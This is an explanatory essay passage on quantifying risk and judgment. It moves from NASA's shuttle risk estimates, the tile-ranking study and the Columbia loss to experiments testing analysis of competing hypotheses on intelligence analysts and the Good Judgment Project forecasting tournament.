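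As with Sherman Kent's colleagues and the phrase "serious possibility", people at NASA discovered how far apart their views were only when someone asked for odds. The thousandfold disagreement between managers and the engineers who reported to them was worth finding whichever side was right, but unfortunately Feynman found it after the accident.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or they may have believed the figure because they did not know what their own engineers thought. In either case, he thought the worst effect of this false assurance was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the shuttle as if it were an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among those who died on Challenger.

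It is harder to show that the figure caused the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that managers had followed NASA's rules and had gradually come to regard damaged seals as normal. Engineers warned against launching in the cold, but the launch procedure required quantitative data to cancel a flight, which they did not have. NASA thus required numbers from people who thought the launch was dangerous, although it accepted an unsupported number from people who thought it was safe.

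### What 24 safe flights could prove

Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, NASA had a 79% chance of completing those 24 safely. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. The 24 safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers', which is hardly a reason to prefer it. Even at a risk of 1 in 10, NASA would have had an 8% chance of 24 safe flights. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for 820 years. A single loss is much more informative, because it is 1,000 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000.

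Feynman pointed out that if failures are not very rare, flights will show problems and near misses well before a disaster. Earlier shuttle flights had such near misses, when hot gas leaked past O-rings and eroded them by differing amounts, for reasons that nobody fully understood. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis by Kaplan, which showed that these near misses could have revealed a much higher risk before the Challenger disaster.

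Officials found the same events reassuring. On one flight, the gas had eaten a third of the way through the radius of an O-ring. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. Even though the bridge still stands, its design has failed because the beam should not have cracked at all.

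Engineers had built a mathematical model of the erosion by fitting a curve to data from a similar material. Feynman wrote of the model, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Some of the data points lay at twice the value on the curve and others at half.

He described the same drift in the rules for the main engines. NASA at first required test samples to run for twice as long as the engine being certified. When inspectors found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit for those blades. It also stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a completely broken blade, so no engine had failed by that definition.

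After the accident, a National Academies committee reviewed the shuttle's risk management and distinguished two kinds of confidence. "Psychological" confidence, which NASA had been getting from safe flights, comes from believing that one is highly competent. "Engineering" confidence comes from understanding the system in depth. The committee thought NASA needed both.

### Ranking the heat-shield tiles

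After Challenger, NASA and its contractors reviewed the Critical Items List, which grew from 2,369 items to 4,686. The longer list did little to help them decide what to fix first. NASA also asked Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, to study part of the shuttle. Ruvinsky (2003), in *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality*, recounts that she passed over the O-rings because she expected NASA to work on them "to death". "Let's try to get the next one," she reasoned, and chose the tiles that protect the orbiter from re-entry heat. She and Paul Fischbeck, then a graduate student, delivered their report in December 1990.

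They divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each, which they list in a later paper, *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*. The first is the chance that a tile comes off because of debris or a poor bond. The second is the chance that neighbouring tiles, exposed by the gap, also come off. The third is the chance that heat burns through the skin, given the size of the bare patch. The last is the chance that the burn-through destroys equipment the orbiter can't fly without.

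An example with invented numbers for two zones shows why all four matter. The hot zone gets the most heat, but little debris hits it and little of importance lies underneath. The cooler zone is in the path of debris and covers vital equipment. For simplicity, the example assumes that only patches of several tiles can burn through.

| | Hot zone | Cooler zone |
|---|---|---|
| A tile comes off | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
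| Neighbouring tiles follow | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Heat burns through the skin | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Vital equipment fails | 1 in 10 | 4 in 5 |
| All four happen | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 12,500 |

An inspector who prioritized by temperature would start with the hot zone, although the cooler zone is 40 times as dangerous. The hot zone would be the more dangerous one only if the analysts had overestimated the cooler zone's danger, relative to the hot zone's, by a factor of more than 40.

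Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, and that some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. On those figures, the average tile in that 15% carried about 32 times as much risk as the average tile outside it. They recommended that NASA inspect the bonds of the critical tiles and reinforce the insulating foam on the tank and boosters, which could come loose at take-off and hit the tiles. They calculated that such maintenance improvements could cut the probability of a tile-related accident by about 70%. Since tiles contributed about 10% of the shuttle's total risk, that would have cut the total by about 7%.

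The analysis also revealed a problem in NASA's organisation. Marshall, in Alabama, managed the external tank, while the Kennedy Space Center, in Florida, managed the tiles. The two centres worked independently, so the people responsible for the tank's foam did not deal with the damage it caused to the tiles.

### What NASA adopted, and the loss of Columbia

The new ranking changed what some people at NASA inspected, but the centres responded differently. Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that managers at Kennedy carried out special tests on the critical zones and that maintenance staff used the ranking alongside their temperature charts. Paté-Cornell heard that Marshall had strengthened the attachment of the foam, and that managers at Johnson had seen no reason to change tile maintenance. This is her own account and partly second-hand, but it includes a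 refusal as well as successes.

On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry. Foam from the external tank had struck its left wing at launch. Paté-Cornell had a good idea of the cause within minutes, and she presented the tile study to the accident investigators later that month. She told Ruvinsky that the study was a risk analysis and not a prediction, although it looked like a forecast that had come true.

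She was right to be careful. The investigators found that foam had critically damaged the leading edge of the wing, according to findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Reinforced carbon panels covered that edge, not tiles, so even perfectly bonded tiles would not have saved Columbia. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had studied a different part of the heat shield, but they had identified the source of the danger and the divided management behind it. Attaching the foam more firmly might have saved the shuttle.

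The danger from foam had also grown since 1990. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that, to comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam. Many more pieces then struck the orbiter, and by the paper's account the total risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%. A ranking made in 1990 would have accounted for this increase only if someone had kept it up to date.

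The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA's tools for judging debris damage were inadequate. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the Board adds that safety staff often accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support", even when they had tools for a fuller assessment.

### Estimates for the whole shuttle

NASA began commissioning assessments of the whole shuttle soon after Challenger, initially because it still needed approval to launch Galileo. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe the early assessments, and Benjamin and colleagues chart several more. Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* gives the figure NASA was quoting when Columbia was lost. The later assessments come from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, and from a study in which NASA considered flying the shuttle beyond 2010.

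| Assessment | Chance of losing the shuttle, per flight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| For the Galileo launch (ascent only) | 1 in 78 | Paté-Cornell and Dillon |
| 1995 | between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 | Paté-Cornell and Dillon |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| Quoted in 2003 | 1 in 145 | Scientific American |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 | Hamlin and colleagues |
| About 2008 | 1 in 77 | NASA |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 | Hamlin and colleagues |

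None of these estimates is close to 1 in 100,000. Even 1 in 145 implies a better than even chance of losing a shuttle over 113 flights, the number NASA had flown by then.

Hamlin and colleagues say their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees closely with experience, since NASA had lost two shuttles in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because two losses in 129 flights are compatible with any constant risk from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 18. The estimate also describes the shuttle as it was in 2009, while most of the 129 flights used earlier, more dangerous versions.

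Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimated how dangerous earlier versions of the Shuttle had been. She started from the latest risk model and worked backwards through the programme's major redesigns, recalculating the risk at each stage. She put the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger. An earlier version of the estimate, which Westgard (2011) quotes from a newspaper in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, was 1 in 9 for the first nine flights. If Hamlin's estimates are right, the engineers Feynman cited were too optimistic by a factor of ten, the managers were too optimistic by a factor of 10,000, and NASA was lucky to get as far as the 25th flight.

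The risk fell in steps. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, dropped by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger, rose when the foam changed, and fell by about 35% after Columbia. Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, observes that the risk decreased "only after something fails and it gets 'fixed'".

A better model would not have removed the need for such lessons. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed assessment just before Challenger would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the true risk, because analysts would have underrated both booster failures and debris. That estimate would still have been 2,000 times the managers' figure. Benjamin and colleagues may be underrating what analysts could have known, since the first Galileo study had already put the boosters at the top of its list.

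Omissions affected the rankings as well as the totals. To limit its cost, the 1995 assessment left out components assumed to be unimportant. It also included micrometeoroid strikes only on the tiles. By 2009, strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the largest single risk, at 31% of the total, partly because engineers had discovered after Columbia how easily an impact could damage the carbon panels. Foam and other launch debris fell from first in 2006 to third, because NASA had reduced the loss of foam and introduced inspections, repairs and plans to rescue a stranded crew.

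NASA advised in the extension study that these assessments work best for comparing risks and giving a range, and that a single average can promote "an overly simplistic" understanding. Boyer is more cautious about the common saying that people should trust the ranking but not the absolute estimate. The ranking is also open to challenge if analysts used different methods for different parts of the shuttle.

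Shuttle managers came to use the model when making decisions. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* mentions upgrades to the auxiliary power units, flight readiness reviews and whether to send a crew to the Hubble Space Telescope.

### Could engineers have ranked the tiles without numbers?

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck could have learned some of what they did without arithmetic. Someone could have seen that the tank threatened the tiles just by following a piece of foam from a system managed in Alabama to one managed in Florida. Boyer says that a risk assessment mostly confirms what engineers already thought, and that doing one gets people from different disciplines to talk to each other. A careful review without probabilities could have had the same effect.

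The Critical Items List could show that losing tiles might destroy the shuttle, but not which tiles to inspect first. The temperature charts ranked them by only one of four factors. Engineers might have done better by overlaying three maps showing where debris struck, where the heat was greatest and where vital equipment lay. Giving priority to zones marked on all three would probably have identified many of the critical tiles. But the maps would not have shown how to rank a zone that was high on one and middling on the others, or whether the top group carried half the risk or 85% of it. Managers would have needed to know that share before concentrating inspections on the top group.

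In two pilot studies that NASA commissioned after Challenger, analysts found important accident scenarios that qualitative reviews had overlooked. They calculated that parts rated below Criticality 1 could contribute as much as 30% of the risk. They also showed that an extra auxiliary power unit provides a backup but adds another possible source of leaks of hydrazine, a flammable fuel. Whether the extra unit is worth having depends on how the probability of needing it compares with the probability that it leaks.

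Feynman most admired the shuttle programme's software testing, which did not depend on failure probabilities. A separate team tested the flight software as a hostile customer would and treated any error as very serious. Programmers can run software thousands of times without endangering anyone, but tile inspectors had almost no failures to learn from. When Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck did their study, only two tiles had failed in flight, and neither failure had harmed the orbiter's skin. The shuttle retired without losing a crew to a failed tile, and their ranking was never tested.

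## Analysis of competing hypotheses, tested on intelligence analysts

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck both broke the tile problem into written steps and put probabilities on them, so their study cannot show how much the writing alone helped. Intelligence agencies have relied mainly on the writing. They train analysts in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step written procedures meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias. In the best-known one, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts grade each piece of evidence against each explanation but do not estimate probabilities. If writing out one's reasoning improves judgment, people who use ACH should reach more accurate conclusions than people who don't. Researchers have tested this in several trials, including one with 50 working analysts.

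### How the techniques became compulsory

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, and others introduced structured techniques as optional aids. In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress required analysts to use them, and Britain made similar reforms. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) traces the change to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which people blamed partly on intelligence failures. Before the invasion, US analysts had settled early on the view that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some of the evidence came from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of a biological weapons programme. Many observers blamed this early judgment on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

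Congress acted before anyone had shown that the techniques worked. Heuer had called his own method "surprisingly effective" and "proven" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, and a 2009 US government manual made a similar claim without citing evidence. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the research institute RAND Corporation, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) wrote that the agencies had still made little effort to test the techniques. Agencies graded samples of their finished reports for quality but not for accuracy, and most did not track which reports had used a technique. Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and one in three said they never used the techniques.

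### Counting only the evidence against

In the version of ACH that Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, reproduce, an analyst has to:

1. list all the possible hypotheses, which must exclude one another;
2. list the relevant evidence, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see but does not;
3. draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis, using a double mark for especially strong evidence;
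4. delete evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the hypotheses;
5. add up the inconsistent marks in each column, and treat the hypothesis with the lowest total as the most likely;
6. check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misread;
7. report the conclusion and explain why the other hypotheses lost;
8. list future observations that would support or undermine it.

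Heuer thought analysts pay too much attention to evidence for their favourite hypothesis, and he meant the fifth step to correct this. The step resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and his co-authors think it misapplies that principle. Popper was discussing universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report can seldom refute these outright.

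The rule can also produce odd results. Suppose an analyst grades five items from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Only the negative grades count, so B wins with −1 against A's −2, although four items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B.

The totals depend, too, on how readily an analyst gives a double mark. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All of them give A a total of −5. The first analyst gives all three of B's items double marks, so B scores −6 and A wins. The second gives only two double marks, and the hypotheses tie. The third gives none, so B scores −3 and wins. (Mandel and his co-authors devised this example, but their paper gives the first and third results the wrong way round.)

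Anyone who compared the three matrices could at least see where the analysts differed. Heuer recommended ACH for controversial issues partly because it leaves this kind of audit trail.

### A captive from one of four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Dhami and colleagues studied the written work of the same 50 analysts, so the two papers describe a single experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 analysts to take half a day's training and then use ACH on a problem. The other 25, the control group, tackled the problem however they liked and had their training afterwards.

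Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the local population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts learned which of 12 characteristics the man had and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. In the story he had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could treat his answers as accurate.

The right probabilities can be calculated. Before any evidence about the man, the odds of Conda to Dengo are 0.30/0.45, or 2 to 3. Each characteristic multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if he is Conda divided by its probability if he is Dengo. He speaks Zimban, as do 75% of the Conda and 25% of the Dengo, which gives a ratio of 3. He has no political affiliation, which is true of 25% of the Conda and 75% of the Dengo, so this ratio is one-third and cancels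 the first. Four characteristics are equally common in both tribes, and another four cancel out in pairs. That leaves his traditional clothing and his skin colour, each 1.5 times as common among the Conda. Together they give a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, so the final odds are 2/3 × 2.25, or 1.5. Including the other two tribes, the probabilities are 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

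The correct answer depends heavily on base rates, the tribes' shares of the population. Someone who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly but treated the tribes as equally large would have picked Acanda, with a probability of 36%, although it is the least likely tribe. None of ACH's eight steps includes base rates.

Counting inconsistencies does not fix the method. If an analyst marks a characteristic as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of its members match the man, Acanda, Bango and Conda get five marks each and Dengo gets seven. Dengo therefore comes last, although it is the second most likely tribe. Two of the characteristics count against all four tribes, and deleting them does not change the ranking. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 trained analysts ranked at least two tribes equal, compared with three of the 16 control analysts who ranked all four.

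### Better records, no better answers

The training clearly changed how the analysts worked.

| | Trained in ACH (25) | Control group (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the evidence | 23 | 17 |
| Considered how well each item told the tribes apart | 20 | 8 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 | 1 |
| Used base rates | 3 | 13 |

Some of this only shows that people follow instructions, because the trained group's answer sheet told them to check the sensitivity of their conclusions and the control group's did not mention it. But both sheets asked which items best distinguished the tribes, so the difference of 20 to 8 is harder to dismiss. The trained analysts were also much better at rating the usefulness of the evidence. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of how much each characteristic helped, compared with 0.17 for the control group.

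None of this made their conclusions more accurate. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 control analysts who reached a conclusion. Random guessing would have produced about six in each group.

After the written task, everyone gave a probability for each tribe. Mandel and his co-authors scored these by mean absolute error, the average gap between the stated probability and the calculated one. The error was 0.26 for the trained group and 0.21 for the control group. This difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error ranges from training lowering the error by 0.02 to raising it by 0.11. The results are consistent with a small benefit from training but are evidence against a large one, at least on this task.

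The trained analysts did not follow ACH closely. Only five relied solely on evidence inconsistent with the hypotheses, as the training required. Another 19 weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, which is better reasoning than the rule they had learned. Only one applied the same grading standard to all the evidence. For nine of the 25, the final conclusion did not match their own matrix, and a matrix is of little use as an audit trail if the analyst reached the conclusion another way. In the control group, all 16 analysts whose work the researchers could check reached the conclusion that their notes implied.

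The experiment compared one prescribed procedure with whatever structure analysts chose for themselves. The control group had to explain their conclusions on paper, and 16 of them drew a matrix without being told to. A poor result for ACH therefore does not show that analysts would do just as well without writing their reasoning down.

### What the probabilities made possible

Asking for probabilities exposed a mistake that the matrices did not. The four tribes covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the control group. The researchers also asked how likely the man was to belong to a friendly tribe (Bango or Dengo) or a hostile one (Acanda or Conda). Those two answers added up to nearly 100%, although they covered the same four tribes. The contradiction is visible only because people gave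 numbers, as with the NASA managers who gave the same risk for the shuttle and for its engines.

Researchers can also correct such contradictions. Mandel and his co-authors replaced each analyst's probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100%, a process they call coherentizing. For example, if someone gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 20 points too high, so taking five points off each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the mean absolute error of all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. Averaging the corrected answers cut it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging the corrected answers of as few as three analysts achieved much of the gain.

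This is the experiment's strongest result in favour of numbers, but it looks less impressive when compared with some simple alternatives. The errors in the table for equal probabilities and for population shares can be calculated from the figures in the task.

| Probabilities given | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Trained group | 0.26 |
| Control group | 0.21 |
| All 50 analysts, corrected | 0.15 |
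| 25% for every tribe | 0.13 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.10 |
| All 50 analysts, corrected and averaged | 0.09 |

Someone who wrote down 25% four times, without reading anything about the captive, would have beaten the average analyst in either group. Copying the population shares would have done almost as well as pooling 50 analysts. Correcting and averaging random numbers brings them close to 25% each, so their error also falls by more than half. Mandel and his co-authors noticed this and warned against crediting the whole improvement to the wisdom of crowds. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it cannot do for random numbers. The analysts' answers therefore contained some information, though it was hard to see in any one person's answer.

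These gains depend on having numbers, but using numbers in a procedure does not guarantee better answers. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that led people through the probability calculation step by step, and found that neither improved accuracy.

Short lessons in handling probabilities have had better results. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts brief instruction in organising numerical evidence. Before the instruction, 53% consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable, and afterwards 83% did. The analysts became more consistent, which tends to go with accuracy but is not the same thing.

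### How far the result extends

The 50 analysts were mostly novices, with an average of 14 months' experience, and had only half a day of training. Unlike intelligence work, their task came with exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses and a source who could not lie. The unequal base rates put ACH at a disadvantage, which would be smaller if the hypotheses had started out about equally likely. The calculated answer also assumes that the 12 characteristics are independent within each tribe, which the story did not say.

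Mandel and his co-authors reply that if ACH does not help with an easy problem, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with a murkier one. This argument is too hasty, because in real cases an analyst may never think of the right hypothesis, and the first two steps of ACH are meant to prevent that. The experiment could barely test those steps, because the researchers supplied all the hypotheses and evidence. Even so, eight control analysts overlooked some of the evidence, compared with only two trained ones.

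In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) later tested ACH with less tidy evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, based on background checks with verdicts such as "likely" and tips from informants of varying reliability. The cases had no right answer, so the researchers could not score accuracy. They checked instead whether each participant's judgments were consistent with one another and with the participant's own reading of the evidence. The ACH users did no better on any of these tests.

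ACH can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. In the comparison with the step-by-step calculation, some participants had two pieces of evidence that always went together, so the second added nothing to the first. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH users tended to rate the two as independent, especially when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A matrix with a separate row for each item may encourage this error, which also made early reactor estimates too low. Karvetski and Mandel also report that the participants' pooled probabilities were more accurate before they used ACH than afterwards.

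### Does the technique reduce bias?

Heuer designed ACH to reduce confirmation bias, which a technique could do without much improving accuracy on a particular task. In MITRE's *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an early experiment with 24 people, ACH reduced the bias among those with no experience of intelligence work but not among analysts, partly because the analysts showed less bias to begin with.

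Coulthart reviewed the research on 12 techniques and was more favourable. His dissertation reports moderate to strong evidence for three of them, including ACH, and in a 2017 article he described ACH's evidence base as "highly credible". Mandel and his co-authors object that the studies of ACH were small, often lacked a suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy. Their case is stronger, since a handful of experiments like MITRE's cannot support that verdict. Coulthart's own findings also cast doubt on the fifth step of ACH, because he concluded that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis.

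Later trials have mostly been unfavorable to ACH. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on 191 law students in which both the ACH group and the control group mostly looked for evidence that might clear a suspect. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix. The paper's own experiment, on 161 university students and staff, tested only the matrix's layout. The ACH layout did not reduce confirmation bias, but turning the matrix on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, did. The researchers also tested 62 Dutch military analysts, most of whom did not show the bias.

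The Dutch analysts' lack of bias may depend on the test. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire on how people test their beliefs, and found confirmation bias in analysts who prepare one European country's national risk assessment. Bias fell after a 40-minute session, both in the analysts and in a group of students. The session explained common biases and included an exercise modelled on NASA's decision to launch Challenger. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions after the session.

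The most recent trial tested ACH on people with a reason to be biased. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with knowledge of credibility assessment a summary of a child sexual abuse case. They told each participant that they were working for the defence, the accessory prosecution (which represents the victim) or the court. Those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the witness more than those working for the prosecution did. ACH did not significantly change this difference or how credible people found the testimony. The control group followed the usual German procedure, which already involves trying to refute alternative hypotheses, so the trial shows only that ACH added little to that procedure.

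Mandel, Dhami and Karvetski openly criticise ACH and have between them run many of the experiments with unfavourable results. But they had no part in Otzipka and Volbert's trial, whose results were also unfavourable.

### Well-documented reasoning and accurate judgment

Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that accuracy is the wrong test of these techniques. A well-founded forecast of 80% will still look wrong one time in five, so he preferred to judge the quality of the analysis. This is a reasonable objection to scoring analysts on a few real events, but it does not apply to the UK experiment, which compared the analysts' probabilities with calculated ones rather than with the captive's actual tribe.

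Artner and colleagues judged the quality of a small sample of US intelligence reports and found that the minority using structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others. They could not tell whether the techniques were the reason, because the analysts who chose to use them may already have been more thorough or may have been working on more open-ended questions.

An experiment with a web application called TRACE provides stronger evidence, because its designers compared different ways of working on the same problems. TRACE lets people do their analysis in any order, and its users produced better reasoning than people working unaided and people using a technique with a fixed sequence of steps. That technique resembled ACH, but had no matrix and let people count supporting evidence. The result suggests that some kinds of structure help people write better arguments,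 but that a rigid sequence may not. The participants were members of the public with university degrees, and the designers measured the quality of their reasoning, not whether their conclusions were right.

Better-documented reasoning is easier to review and update, but it is not always more accurate, as the UK experiment showed. The trained analysts overlooked less evidence and rated its usefulness more accurately, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. In the control group, people who were better at judging which evidence was useful also tended to give more accurate probabilities, while the trained group showed almost no such relationship. Mandel and his co-authors speculate that ACH directs analysts' attention to one item of evidence at a time and then gives them only a crude rule for combining the items.

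They also report that many people who teach these techniques to analysts see "nothing to lose" by using them. But using them could make readers less skeptical than they should be. An official who receives a completed matrix may reasonably assume that the analyst used it to reach the conclusion, and that assumption would have been wrong for nine of the 25 trained analysts.

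## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Most of the experiments on ACH used invented cases, because the truth in real intelligence work may stay hidden for years. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, avoided this problem by asking about real events that would be settled within months. From 2011 to 2015, it ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and built experiments into their entry, which let them measure whether people became more accurate and whether the exercise changed how they thought.

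### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. The project paid them up to $250 a year for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy, and displayed the best Brier scores on leader boards. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could revise their forecasts at any time.

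In the first year the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of training or to a control group with none. One kind took about 45 minutes and taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls and models, and to guard against overconfidence. The other taught people to imagine a wider range of futures. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions online in teams. In the second year they put the 60 best performers, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

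Mellers and colleagues use Brier's original 0–2 scale. Halving their second-year scores gives these figures (lower is better).

| When people made the forecast | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
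| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork lowered the scores of untrained people by 17% in the first week of a question and 38% in the last. Training added little to teamwork, and trained teams beat untrained ones only in the middle weeks.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training through all four years. The training never took more than an hour, but it improved scores by about 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which lessons they had used. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past events were more accurate, while those who said they had reviewed their earlier forecasts were less accurate, probably because people mostly do this after a mistake.

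The project's 2015 analysis, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. Teams did about 10% better than individuals, according to *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (Pharmacy Times). Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy.

The superforecasters' scores were between 32% and 56% lower, meaning more accurate, than those of ordinary trained teams. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for regular teams. Because the researchers chose them for their past results and then grouped them together, the comparison can't separate the effect of elite teams from that of talent and effort. Their success was not just luck, however. People who had merely been lucky one year would have fallen back towards the average the next, and *Identifying and cultivating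 superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters avoided this two years in a row.

### What the scores measure

Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

Variability depends only on how often the events happen, so it reflects the questions rather than the forecaster. The calibration term is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution is higher when a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that turn out differently.

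Suppose it rains on three days out of ten, as in Brier's example. Variability is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A forecaster who says 30% every day has calibration and resolution terms of zero, and so scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% on five days, three of which are wet, and 0% on the other five, which are all dry. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a resolution of 0.09, and so scores 0.12.

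Training, teamwork and elite teams improved both calibration and resolution. Most forecasters remained somewhat overconfident, especially when they claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update.

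A single question is a poor test of a forecasting method. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question and untrained individuals about 0.66, where lower is better, so this result alone would suggest that the training did harm.

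The project won by combining forecasts. Its statisticians gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. The usual reason for this last step is that forecasters have different information. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would often be more confident than any of them. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into about 84%.

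Averaging forecasts can also provide some of the accuracy that people gain from training. In the fourth year, the average forecast of trained forecasters was no more accurate than that of untrained forecasters, perhaps because averaging had already cancelled many of the errors that training corrects. An organisation that only wants an accurate number may do better to recruit more forecasters than to train the ones it has.

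### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues found in the project's data that rounding probabilities to verbal categories makes forecasts less accurate. The size of the loss depends on the categories and on the forecaster.

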